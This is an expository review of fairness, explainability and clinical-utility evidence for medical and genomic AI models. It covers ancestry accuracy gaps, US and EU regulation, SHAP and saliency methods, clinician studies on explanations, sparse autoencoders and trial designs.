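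A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many DNA variants to estimate a person's disease risk or a trait such as height. Martin and colleagues compared the accuracy of scores for 17 traits, built mostly on European data. Average accuracy was about 37% lower in people of South Asian ancestry, 50% lower in people of East Asian ancestry and 78% lower in people of African ancestry than in people of European ancestry. One reason is that many variants in a score are only markers for a nearby variant that affects the trait, and how often people inherit the two together differs between populations.

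In *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum* (2023), Ding and colleagues measured each person's genetic distance from the training data and found that accuracy fell steadily as the distance grew, with an average correlation of −0.95 across 84 traits. Accuracy fell even among people whom researchers would all label as European. A single accuracy figure for "Europeans" or "Hispanics" therefore hides a lot of variation within the group.

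Variant predictors can also put people of non-European ancestry at a disadvantage. *Using multiplexed functional data to reduce variant classification inequities in underrepresented populations* (Dawood et al., 2024) compared about 214,000 people of European-like ancestry with 207,000 others, and found that the second group had more variants of uncertain significance in every medical specialty examined. When the study reclassified uncertain variants in BRCA1, TP53 and PTEN, evidence from population frequencies and computer predictors disadvantaged people of non-European ancestry, while evidence from laboratory experiments that test every possible variant in a gene did not. The experimental evidence also resolved enough uncertain variants to compensate for the original gap. This is a good argument for funding such experiments, at least for genes where a suitable one exists.

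A randomised trial has shown that patients can get worse treatment when a model covers their ancestry poorly. The COAG trial, which Kimmel and colleagues published in 2013, tested a formula that used patients' genes to choose the starting dose of warfarin, a blood thinner that is dangerous at the wrong dose. Among 1,015 patients, the formula did no better overall than one using clinical information alone. With either formula, patients' blood was in the safe range about 45% of the time. This average hid a worse result for Black patients, whose blood was in the safe range 35.2% of the time with the genetic formula and 43.5% with the clinical one. The genetic formula included two variants of the gene CYP2C9 that are common in Europeans but left out several that matter more in people of African ancestry.

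### Tissue slides: smaller gaps with better models

In *Demographic bias in misdiagnosis by computational pathology models* (2024), Vaidya, Chen and colleagues trained models on pathology slides from public collections such as The Cancer Genome Atlas and tested them on patients from Boston hospitals. With common methods, the AUC was higher for white patients than for Black patients, by 3.0 percentage points for classifying breast cancer subtypes, 10.9 for lung cancer subtypes and 16.0 for predicting IDH1 mutations in brain tumours. Using representations from foundation models shrank these gaps more than the usual corrections for bias did, but didn't close them.

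*Contrastive learning enhances fairness in pathology artificial intelligence systems* (2025) reports significant performance gaps by race, sex or age in 29.3% of diagnostic tasks across 20 types of cancer. Its correction, FAIR-Path, trains the model to represent slides with the same diagnosis similarly, whichever group the patient belongs to, and to keep different diagnoses apart. This removed 88.5% of the disparities, and it reduced the gaps by 91.1% in 15 outside groups of patients. These results concern diagnosis, and the method has not yet been shown to work as well for predicting response to a drug, where labels are scarcer and noisier.

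The FAIR-Path team also found that some mutations are more common in certain populations, which contributed to the gaps. So part of what looks like bias can be real biology that the model saw too rarely in training. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) describes a useful way to separate the two. The researchers built training sets with different demographic imbalances to see whether a gap depended on the data or remained regardless. Another remedy is to collect the missing slides, as with *The PAR dataset* (2025), which contains prostate biopsies from a Middle Eastern population.

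Doctors have biases too, so a model's bias should be compared with theirs. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared a chest X-ray model with radiologists on the same images. The model's gaps between groups were consistently larger than the radiologists', and it missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients. This result may not apply to tissue slides, and few slide studies include the same comparison. Without it, we can't tell whether a hospital that adopts a biased model would treat patients less equally than before.

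### Small groups often can't settle the question

Suppose a slide model finds 450 of 500 responders (90%) in the largest group of patients and 16 of 20 (80%) in a smaller group. The 95% confidence intervals are 87% to 92% and 58% to 92%. The interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +32 percentage points, so the model might be slightly better at finding responders in the smaller group, or its detection rate there might be about 32 points lower.

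A developer could truthfully report "no significant difference" here, but that would not be evidence that the model is fair. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap, the test would need about 130 responders from the smaller group. If 30% of patients respond and the group makes up 5% of all patients, that means testing almost 9,000 people, and very few drug trials are that large.

*Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* covers a model that reads pathology reports. Removing the features that also predicted race changed the model's performance by at most 1.1 points for white, Black and Asian patients. Performance varied more in smaller groups, where the researchers could not measure the effect precisely.

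A developer can narrow the interval by recruiting more people from small groups into the test data, or by pooling results from several hospitals or trials, as the developers of ArteraAI Prostate did when they compared African American men with other men. Merging all the small groups into one "non-white" category also narrows the interval, but it can hide a failure in one of them. The developer should decide before the test how large a gap would be unacceptable, then report whether the interval rules out a gap that large.

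### What regulators ask for

The FDA warns in its draft guidance that a model may perform worse in groups that are under-represented in its data. It wants drug companies to show that their data include enough representative participants and to describe the model's potential biases. But it doesn't explicitly ask for separate performance estimates by race, sex or age, so a company could arguably follow the draft by reporting one overall AUC and including a paragraph on limitations.

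The European Medicines Agency is more specific. Its reflection paper is also non-binding, but it wants developers to consider over-sampling rare populations and to document any risk of "unfair or discriminatory outcomes" from using the data. Where gaps remain, they should state them and recommend another method for patients the model doesn't suit. The agency even extends this to drug discovery if the results will support an application, and asks companies to check for bias against "non-majority genotypes". It also expects a sensitivity analysis for "minority classes", but that phrase refers to rare outcomes, and a company could do the analysis without looking at any ethnic minority. (The EU AI Act will add a binding duty to examine data for bias.)

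In the United States, the binding rule applies to those who use the model. Under section 92.210 of eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), hospitals and other organisations that receive federal health funding must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". Since May 2025, they must also make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use any of these characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* notes that the term covers even paper flowcharts for sorting patients by urgency.

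The duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, so it covers a simple formula that includes age but not a slide model that receives only an image. Yet models can infer race from medical images with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.99, according to *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, and Howard and colleagues found that the signature a hospital leaves on its slides can reveal patients' ethnicity. The general ban on discrimination still covers such a model, but nobody is required to check whether it discriminates.

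### US policy since 2025

Section 92.210 is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule that created it, but only where they extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. The Federal Register (2026) notice about the judgment lists the affected provisions, and section 92.210 isn't among them. It is less certain how firmly the government will enforce the section. The American College of Radiology pointed to changed priorities, a reorganisation of the health department and the removal of several online resources that helped hospitals comply.

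In a second change, the US health department (HHS) ended "disparate-impact" liability in July 2026 under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin. Previously, a hospital could break the Title VI regulations through a practice with a discriminatory effect, even if it didn't intend to discriminate. Now only intentional discrimination counts, although HHS will still consider statistical gaps as evidence of intent. HHS argues that the old rule went beyond the statute and pushed hospitals towards "racial balancing". The National Health Law Program's *NHeLP Denounces Department of Justice Final Rule Rescinding Historic Anti-Discrimination Protections* opposes a similar change at the Justice Department, arguing that it will make discriminatory effects harder to find and correct.

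HHS's removal of the disparate-impact provisions from its Title VI regulations matters a lot for biological models because their performance gaps between patient groups are nearly always unintended. But section 92.210 rests on a different statute, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) stresses that the change is limited to Title VI, and the Milbank Memorial Fund's *The Trump Administration Comes for Title VI* argues that Section 1557 follows the disparate-impact approach. Until a court decides, a hospital would be unwise to assume that unintended gaps are lawful.

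Hospitals will also get less information. Since January 2025, makers of certified health-record software have had to supply 31 facts about any predictive tool they offer with it. These include a description of the tool's training and test data and, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), whether it uses demographic data. A rule from October 2026 removes the requirement from 28 December. The responsible office said clinicians rarely looked at the information and that safety was a matter for the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) replies that the information's real readers were the hospital committees that choose and monitor software. Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, and without them would struggle to meet their duties under section 92.210 for tools that use race, age or sex.

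A 2022 law requires many late-stage drug trials to have diversity action plans, which set enrolment goals by race, ethnicity, sex and age. The FDA removed its draft guidance on these plans from its website in January 2025 and restored it the next month under a court order. If companies enrol fewer people from small groups, or stop reporting who they enrolled, later developers will have even less data for testing their models.

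### Should race or ancestry be an input?

The best-documented case is a formula that uses a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A 2009 version multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. Many oncologists avoid the chemotherapy drug cisplatin when the estimate is below 60. A white patient with an estimate of 52 might therefore be refused the drug, while a Black patient with the same age, sex and creatinine level would get an estimate of 60 and could receive it.

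Those who favour including race argue that removing it makes predictions less accurate for the people its removal is meant to protect. In 2021 Inker and colleagues compared the formulas' estimates of kidney function with direct measurements. The old formula, which included race, overestimated kidney function by a median of 3.7 units in Black participants and 0.5 in others. Their new formula without race underestimated it by 3.6 in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. Removing race therefore changed the error from an overestimate to an underestimate for Black participants and increased the overestimate for everyone else.

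Opponents reply that race is a crude stand-in for whatever causes the difference. A formula that uses race treats a person with one African grandparent the same as a person with four, and it can include the effects of unequal care as if they were biology. In 2023 the US National Academies advised researchers not to use race as a proxy for genetic variation. The warfarin trial supports this view, because including race in both of its formulas did not make up for the missing variants.

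Measuring the cause directly is usually better than either option. When Inker and colleagues added a second blood marker, cystatin C, the formula without race became more accurate and the difference between groups shrank. The equivalent for a genetic model is to include the variants that matter in each population. Genetic ancestry, measured on a continuous scale, is a reasonable substitute when the cause is unknown. Race seems defensible as an input only if a developer can show that it improves decisions for each group and that no better measurement is available.

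Whichever side is right, developers still need to record race and ancestry for testing. A model that never receives race can still work badly for one group, and nobody can discover this without knowing which patients belong to that group. Section 92.210 may create a poor incentive, because a developer can spare hospitals the duty to identify and mitigate by dropping race as an input, even if the performance gap between groups doesn't shrink.

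### Should a model that works for only some groups be withheld?

If a model improves treatment for patients of European ancestry and nobody knows whether it works for others, withholding it from everyone would make the groups equal by leaving the first worse off, without helping the second. That is a strong reason to allow its use in the first group only. There is also a precedent in BiDil, a heart failure drug that the FDA approved in 2005 for self-identified Black patients. In a trial of 1,050 Black patients, 6.2% of those on the drug died, compared with 10.2% of those on placebo. But the trial enrolled nobody else, so it couldn't show whether other patients would benefit too.

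The main argument against restriction is that a temporary one can last for decades, because a company that can already sell to the largest group has less reason to pay for studies in the others. A restriction is also hard to apply to people of mixed ancestry, and Ding and colleagues' results suggest that any boundary would be arbitrary. In the United States, a hospital that offered a test only to white patients could face a complaint of intentional discrimination, which HHS still investigates. The hospital might face less legal risk if it used the model on everyone and ignored the gap in performance, though the law isn't meant to encourage that.

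A sensible compromise is to restrict the model by something measurable, such as whether its gene panel covers the variants a patient might carry, and to follow the European Medicines Agency's advice to name an alternative for everyone else. The regulator could set a deadline for collecting the missing evidence. The argument for allowing the restricted model is much weaker if a simpler method works nearly as well for all groups. If there are signs of harm in one group, as with warfarin, doctors shouldn't use the model for that group while they wait for a larger study.

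## Must anyone be able to see why the model gave its answer?

All the tests described so far compare a model's predictions with what happened to patients. They do not require anyone to know how the model arrived at a prediction, and nobody, including the developers, knows this for a large foundation model. Experts disagree about whether this lack of understanding should keep such a model out of treatment decisions, and the law leaves most of the question open.

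The dispute involves two properties, interpretability and explainability. A formula that adds up points for age, tumour stage and grade is interpretable, because a doctor can redo the sum. Explainability only requires that some explanation can be given, often an indirect one. For example, a second program might highlight the parts of a slide that influenced the score, even though nobody can follow the calculation.

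### What regulators ask for

The European Medicines Agency sets out the most detailed position in its non-binding reflection paper. The agency prefers transparent models, to promote fairness and accountability and to prevent bias. It may accept an opaque model if the developer provides evidence that transparent models show "unsatisfactory performance or robustness". This is stricter than asking whether the opaque model is better. If a transparent model finds 85% of responders and an opaque one finds 88%, with the same specificity, an assessor could call 85% satisfactory and refuse the opaque model, although the transparent one misses 30 more of every 1,000 responders. The agency doesn't say how large a gap would justify opacity.

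A company that uses an opaque model should supply a general rationale for it, details of its architecture and tuning, and the training and test results. It also needs a plan for monitoring the model and managing the risks of opacity. Whenever possible, it should add methods such as SHAP and LIME to explain both the model as a whole and individual predictions in use. For image models and others that use attention mechanisms, the agency wants maps showing that the model draws on relevant positions in the image or sequence. If a medicine's indication or dose depends on AI, prescribers should get guidance that they can assess critically.

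In its draft guidance, the FDA acknowledges that it may be difficult to understand how a model reaches its conclusions. It therefore asks for "methodological transparency", which means the company describes in its submission how it developed the model. A company could follow the draft by fully describing how it built its model, even if nobody can interpret that model.

Neither US nor EU law clearly requires the answers of most medical AI models to be explainable. In the United States, decision-support software can be exempt from device rules only if clinicians can review the basis for its recommendations, but there is no general duty to make this possible. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be transparent enough for hospitals to interpret the output and use it appropriately. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats this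 as a mandate for explanations, but a developer could argue that clear instructions and honest accuracy figures are enough. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some individual decisions, but only for a separate list of uses that excludes most medical devices.

### How SHAP, LIME and saliency maps work

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, divides one prediction among the model's inputs. It starts from the average prediction, adds the patient's inputs one at a time, and records how much each one changes the result. Because the order matters, it averages over all possible orders:

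SHAP value of input i = average over all orders of [prediction with i and the inputs before it − prediction with only the inputs before it]

Suppose a model predicts a 30% chance of response for the average patient. It predicts 50% given only that gene A is active in the tumour, 40% given only that gene B is active, and 80% given both.

| Order | Points added by A | Points added by B |
|---|---|---|
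| A, then B | 50 − 30 = 20 | 80 − 50 = 30 |
| B, then A | 80 − 40 = 40 | 40 − 30 = 10 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 30 | 20 |

The two values add up to the 50-point difference between the average patient and this one. This is the method's main attraction, but the calculation grows quickly. With 20 inputs there are more than a million combinations of known and unknown inputs, so for thousands of genes the software has to estimate. It also needs a way to represent an unknown gene, and usually fills in values from other patients. If A and B are nearly always active together, this creates combinations that hardly exist in real tumours, and the credit each gene gets depends partly on how the software filled in the missing values.

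LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one patient's data, runs the model on each, and fits a simple formula to the answers, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The formula is valid only for data close to that patient's, and a different definition of "close" can change the formula.

A saliency map colours each part of an image by its influence on the prediction. The simplest kind calculates how much the model's score f would change if pixel x changed slightly:

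saliency of pixel j = |∂f/∂xⱼ|

Attention maps instead show how much weight the model gave each tile of the slide when it combined them. Either kind of map can reveal a crude mistake, such as a prediction based on a pathologist's pen mark beside the tissue, but neither shows which feature of a region mattered. If the map highlights the tumour, the model may have used the shape of the cell nuclei or the hospital's stain, which is also in the tumour. A map would therefore probably not reveal the hospital signatures that Howard and colleagues found in tissue slides.

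Some saliency maps hardly depend on what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the parameters of trained image models with random numbers. Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, still produced similar-looking maps. The maps from plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM changed, as they should. The European Medicines Agency doesn't ask companies to run this check, although it takes little computation.

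Even a perfect explanation of this kind describes the model, not the disease. If gene A gets 30 points, blocking it with a drug may still not help the patient, because A may just be active alongside the gene that drives the tumour.

### Should developers avoid opaque models altogether?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that they should, at least for high-stakes decisions. The argument goes roughly like this:

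1. If an explanation matched an opaque model in every case, we could use the explanation and discard the model.
2. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about the model in some cases, and the user can't tell which.
3. For many problems, an interpretable model can be about as accurate as an opaque one.
4. So developers should build the interpretable model instead of explaining the opaque one.

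The first two steps are hard to dispute if an explanation is supposed to reproduce the model, because an explanation that agrees with the model for 90% of patients misdescribes it for the other 10%. Most of the disagreement is about step 3.

Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, side with Rudin and give an example from cancer genomics. It uses kernels, which are functions that measure how similar two patients are. Each biological pathway (a set of genes that work together) gets its own kernel Kₘ, and the model learns a weight βₘ for each:

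K(patient 1, patient 2) = Σ βₘ Kₘ(patient 1, patient 2)

Training pushes most of the weights to zero, and the remaining ones show which pathways the prediction depends on. A model of this type predicted tumour volume from gene activity at least as accurately as alternatives such as random forests, while using far fewer genes. Random forests are not the strongest alternative available, but on gene perturbations, seven deep-learning models were less accurate than the formula described earlier, which adds two effects together. Step 3 can therefore hold even where one might expect deep learning to be more accurate.

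The argument is much less convincing for tissue slides. A doctor can interpret a patient's age or gene activity but not a single pixel, and nobody has a short formula that turns billions of pixels into a prognosis. Developers can make a model compare parts of an image with stored examples, which Bektaş and Gönen recommend because doctors also reason from past cases. The doctor would still have to trust the model's judgement that two pieces of tissue are alike. Since step 3 is true for some tasks and false for others, it is sensible to build the transparent model first and measure how much performance it loses. The European Medicines Agency asks for something close to this.

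### The argument from aspirin

The philosopher Alex John London reaches almost the opposite conclusion. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. They accept such treatments because there is good evidence that they work. Theories about mechanisms have been less reliable. For a long time, surgeons removed the whole breast and the chest muscles beneath it because of a theory about how cancer spreads, until trials found that less drastic surgery gave similar survival. London therefore thinks that accuracy should come first and that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" if they are less accurate.

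Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, argue that accuracy alone doesn't make patients better. Doctors have to act on a model's predictions, and they may ignore or misapply a model they don't understand. A less accurate model that doctors understand could therefore do more good. Hatherley and colleagues also question whether making a model interpretable has to make it less accurate.

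The comparison to aspirin has another problem. An aspirin tablet is chemically the same in every hospital, and trials measured what happened to people who took it. Most models have only been tested for accuracy on past data, and these tests can miss a dangerous error if the test data contain the same misleading pattern the model learned. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A neural network was among the most accurate, but a simpler, rule-based model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma had died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to send home could have killed some patients with asthma.

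The network had probably learned the same pattern, which would have raised its score on a conventional test. The researchers found the problem only because they could read the other model's rules. A randomised trial could also have revealed it, but after some patients had been harmed. London's argument is therefore good for opaque models that trials have shown to help patients, but much weaker for a model whose only supporting evidence is a high AUC.

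### Can an explanation reassure a doctor about one patient?

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam object to using explanations to justify single decisions, though not to opaque models as such. A heatmap shows which part of an image influenced the model, but the doctor has to guess what the model found there. People tend to assume that the model used the feature they would have used themselves, so a bright patch over an infected lung looks like proof that the model recognised pneumonia, and the doctor can't check whether it did. For decisions about individual patients, Ghassemi and colleagues would rely on thorough validation of the model. They would use explanations to help developers audit a model over many cases.

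Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026), in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*, answer that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgements either, yet we rely on them. They argue that an inexact explanation can still be useful if it helps a doctor predict how the model would respond to different inputs, or decide when to overrule it.

The comparison with human experts is only partly convincing. A colleague who is guessing often sounds unsure, while a language model's explanation can be just as fluent when its answer is wrong. Several researchers have tested whether explanations help doctors overrule bad advice.

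### Experiments with clinicians

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause. They assessed two patients without a model's predictions and six with them. For three of the six, the team had deliberately biased the model. Half of the participants also saw heatmaps explaining the predictions.

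| What the clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, well outside the lungs. This was a clear warning, yet the heatmaps recovered only 2.3 percentage points of the accuracy clinicians had lost (−2.7 to 7.2). The interval allows for a real benefit, but even a gain of 7 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI. The models read X-rays, not tissue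 or genes, but developers of models that read tissue slides use much the same kind of heatmap.

Khanna and colleagues tested written explanations on a treatment choice. They asked 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital to pick the right drug out of five for each of 15 patients. The advice came from GPT-4o, which was right 73% of the time, compared with 62% for the students in an earlier round of questions. Adding an explanation raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. On average the explanations still helped:

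0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ +3.3 points

With effects of this size, explanations would help on average whenever the AI is right more than 44% of the time. The team calls its result a "transparency paradox", which seems a little strong for a net gain. But the explanations made things worse when the AI was wrong, which is when patients most needed the students to protect them from it. In those cases, skilled students who were appropriately unsure of themselves lost 12.4 points.

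Explanations of wrong advice did more harm when the AI showed probabilities. They led to a drop of 6.6 points when it gave its top two drugs with percentages, compared with 3.1 points when it named only one drug. Honest uncertainty estimates are meant to make doctors careful, but a persuasive explanation can apparently cancel that effect.

In most of the more recent experiments, explanations made people follow advice more often without making them better at spotting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised how often participants followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which isn't a significant difference. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) found a much larger effect for supporting citations among 46 physicians. When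 a physician's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, the physician switched 34% of the time without a citation and 77% with one. When the physician was right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their answer 92% of the time without a citation and 35% with one. The answers with citations may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole effect.

Some studies do find that explanations improve clinicians' judgement. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on X-rays. With saliency maps, the radiologists were 4.7 points more accurate than with the AI's predictions alone, and they were more likely both to follow correct predictions and to overrule wrong ones. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes another study in which explanations made clinicians better overall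 at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

The type of explanation may account for some of the disagreement, but the evidence on this also conflicts. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Comparisons with similar cases or familiar medical concepts improved decisions in several studies, while heatmaps more often improved clinicians' opinion of the system. Yet *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a radiography study by Prinster and colleagues in which highlighting features of the image worked better than showing typical examples. Ud Din and colleagues consider the evidence fragile, and they excluded 90 studies because no health professional had evaluated the explanations.

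It is also unclear who benefits. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a dermatology experiment in which experienced physicians resisted wrong AI advice better than lay people did. In Khanna's experiment, wrong advice hurt the more competent students most. Both results could be true, since students aren't experienced physicians.

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) concludes from such findings that developers should concentrate on verifying models instead of explaining them. That goes too far if it means dropping explanations that demonstrably help. It would be more reasonable to test explanations as part of the product, using cases in which the model is wrong. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes another useful test. In ten cases, the researchers secretly shuffled the inputs and their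 contributions in the explanations they gave clinicians. If doctors trust shuffled explanations as much as real ones, the real ones aren't helping them check the model. The European Medicines Agency recommends explanations but asks for neither test.

### What sparse autoencoders find inside biological models

The usual explanation methods, such as SHAP and saliency maps, relate a model's output to its inputs. *Foundational values for foundation models* (Baxter and Germani, 2026) says that foundation models are often too large for these methods. A newer approach examines the numbers a model's neurons compute on the way to its answer. A single neuron is usually hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things. The model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

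A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts. It is a small second network that converts a layer's numbers h into a much longer list of features z, most of which are zero for any one input, and then reconstructs h from that list as ĥ. Training minimises:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises active features, so the network learns to represent each input with only a few features. Researchers then look at where each feature is active and compare the pattern with known biology.

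*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) applied this method to ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences. It found up to 2,548 features per layer that matched up to 143 known biological concepts, such as binding sites and structural motifs. At most 46 of the model's own neurons per layer clearly matched a concept, and they covered only 15 concepts. Some features were also active on proteins that lacked the corresponding label in the database, which helped identify missing labels.

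In 2025, the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all domains of life, used a sparse autoencoder and found features for the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, for sites where regulatory proteins bind, and for viral DNA inserted into bacterial genomes. The training data did not label these elements. *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders* (Le, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for tissue images. Individual features tracked the number of cells of particular types, such as lymphocytes and plasma cells, and did so in a dataset from another source as well.

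These matches are correlations. With thousands of features and hundreds of concepts, some will match by chance, so researchers need to confirm each match on new data. Even a feature that does track lymphocytes may have no influence on the prediction a doctor sees.

### Does the feature cause the prediction?

To find out whether the model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and run the model again. Suppose a slide model predicts a 60% chance of response to an immunotherapy. If they set the lymphocyte feature to zero and the prediction falls to 35%, the model was using that feature. If it stays at 60%, either the model wasn't using the feature or other features carry the same information. The autoencoder's reconstruction is also never perfect, so the model may rely on something the autoencoder left out.

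A few experiments of this kind on proteins show that at least some recognisable features do affect a model's predictions. Simon and Zou increased the activation of a feature for regularly spaced glycine, an amino acid, and ESM-2 then predicted more glycine even at positions where they hadn't intervened. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025) changed features inside the model behind ESMFold, which predicts protein structures. The predicted structure exposed more of its surface to water, although the protein sequence stayed the same.

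Two more steps are needed before that could support a treatment decision. Researchers would first have to show the same for a model that predicts how patients respond to a drug. They would then need separate evidence that the feature affects the patient's response, because a model can depend heavily on lymphocytes even if they have nothing to do with why the drug works. No published study appears to have completed both steps for a model that guides treatment.

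No regulator appears to have relied on sparse autoencoders in a published decision. The European Medicines Agency's request for explainable AI methods is broad enough to include them, and the FDA's draft doesn't exclude them. Their most realistic early use is probably in audits before a model reaches patients. A developer could search a slide model for features that follow the scanner or the hospital instead of the tissue, switch them off, and measure how much accuracy falls. Doctors wouldn't have to interpret anything at the bedside, and a regulator could check the resulting number.

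## What shows that acting on the model helps patients?

Clinical utility is evidence that acting on a model's output improves patients' outcomes. A model can give repeatable scores and correct predictions without helping patients. A developer can show that scores are repeatable by scanning the same slides several times, and that predictions are correct by checking whether patients with high scores respond more often than patients with low ones. Neither kind of study changes anyone's treatment, so neither can show whether acting on the scores would improve outcomes.

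Suppose a model correctly identifies 200 of 1,000 patients as likely to respond to drug B. Doctors would have given B to 120 of them anyway, and 30 of the other 80 decline to switch. Among the 50 who switch, B controls the tumour in ten patients for whom the usual drug would have failed, but causes serious side effects in six who would otherwise have avoided them. Testing 1,000 patients therefore leaves ten better off and six worse off. The same model would do more good in a hospital where few patients already received B. Clinical utility depends on ordinary care and side effects, which the AUC does not measure.

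Fan and colleagues make the same distinction between technical ability and clinical evidence. They want prospective studies at several centres, with clinically meaningful endpoints, before anyone relies on simulators to plan treatment.

### Proving that a model predicts benefit

To show that a model is a predictive biomarker, researchers have to find an interaction between the treatment and the model's result. For a trial that compares a new drug with a standard one, they can write:

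P(response) = b₀ + b₁ × drug + b₂ × marker + b₃ × drug × marker

Here "drug" is 1 for the new drug and 0 for the standard one, and "marker" is 1 for patients the model flags (model-positive) and 0 for the rest (model-negative). The new drug's advantage is b₁ in model-negative patients and b₁ + b₃ in model-positive patients. The interaction b₃ is the difference between the two. b₂ only measures prognosis.

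A common mistake is to test the drug separately in each group and compare the verdicts, as in this made-up trial:

| | Responses, new drug | Responses, standard drug | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-positive | 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 15 points (1 to 29) |
| Model-negative | 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 10 points (−4 to 24) |

The gain is statistically significant only in model-positive patients, but this does not show that the drug works only for them. b₃ is 15 − 10 = 5 points, with an interval of about −14 to 24, so the drug may work equally well in both groups, or even better in the model-negative one.

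Detecting an interaction as large as the drug's overall effect also takes about four times as many patients as detecting the overall effect, if the two patient groups are equal in size. Each group's estimate uses half the patients, so it has twice the variance, and subtracting one estimate from the other doubles the variance again.

A purely prognostic model can still inform a decision when a drug reduces every patient's risk by the same proportion. If a drug halves the risk of relapse, it lowers a 20% risk by 10 percentage points but a 4% risk by only 2, so the patient at lower risk might reasonably decline it. But this reasoning assumes that the drug halves the risk in both patients, which again takes a randomised trial to establish.

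### Three ways to run the test

The cheapest design reuses a finished randomised trial. Researchers run the frozen model on stored samples from before treatment and test for an interaction between its predictions and the treatment. In 2009 Simon, Paik and Hayes set out when such a reanalysis counts as strong evidence. Enough patients must have usable samples, the measurements must be reliable, researchers must fix the analysis plan beforehand, and at least one similar trial should confirm the result.

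Researchers can instead start a new trial, run the model on everyone, and randomise treatment within the model-positive and model-negative groups. This tests whether the effect of current treatments differs between the two groups, but doctors have to be willing to give either treatment to either group.

The most direct test of clinical utility is a randomised trial in which some patients' doctors receive the model's output and other patients' doctors treat as usual.

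| Design | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stored samples from a finished trial | Whether the model predicts benefit from the treatments of that time | Missing samples, outdated treatments |
| Randomising treatment within each model group | Whether the model predicts benefit from current treatments | Years of follow-up, many patients |
| Randomising use of the model | Whether patients do better when doctors have it | Most patients get the same treatment either way |

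Suppose the model changes treatment for a quarter of patients and raises their chance of success from 50% to 60%. In a trial that randomised all patients to treatment with or without the model, the success rates of the two arms would differ by only 2.5 percentage points. Researchers would need about 12,500 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If they first ran the model on everyone and randomised only the patients whose treatment would change, they would need only about 770, though they would have to test about 3,100 to find them.

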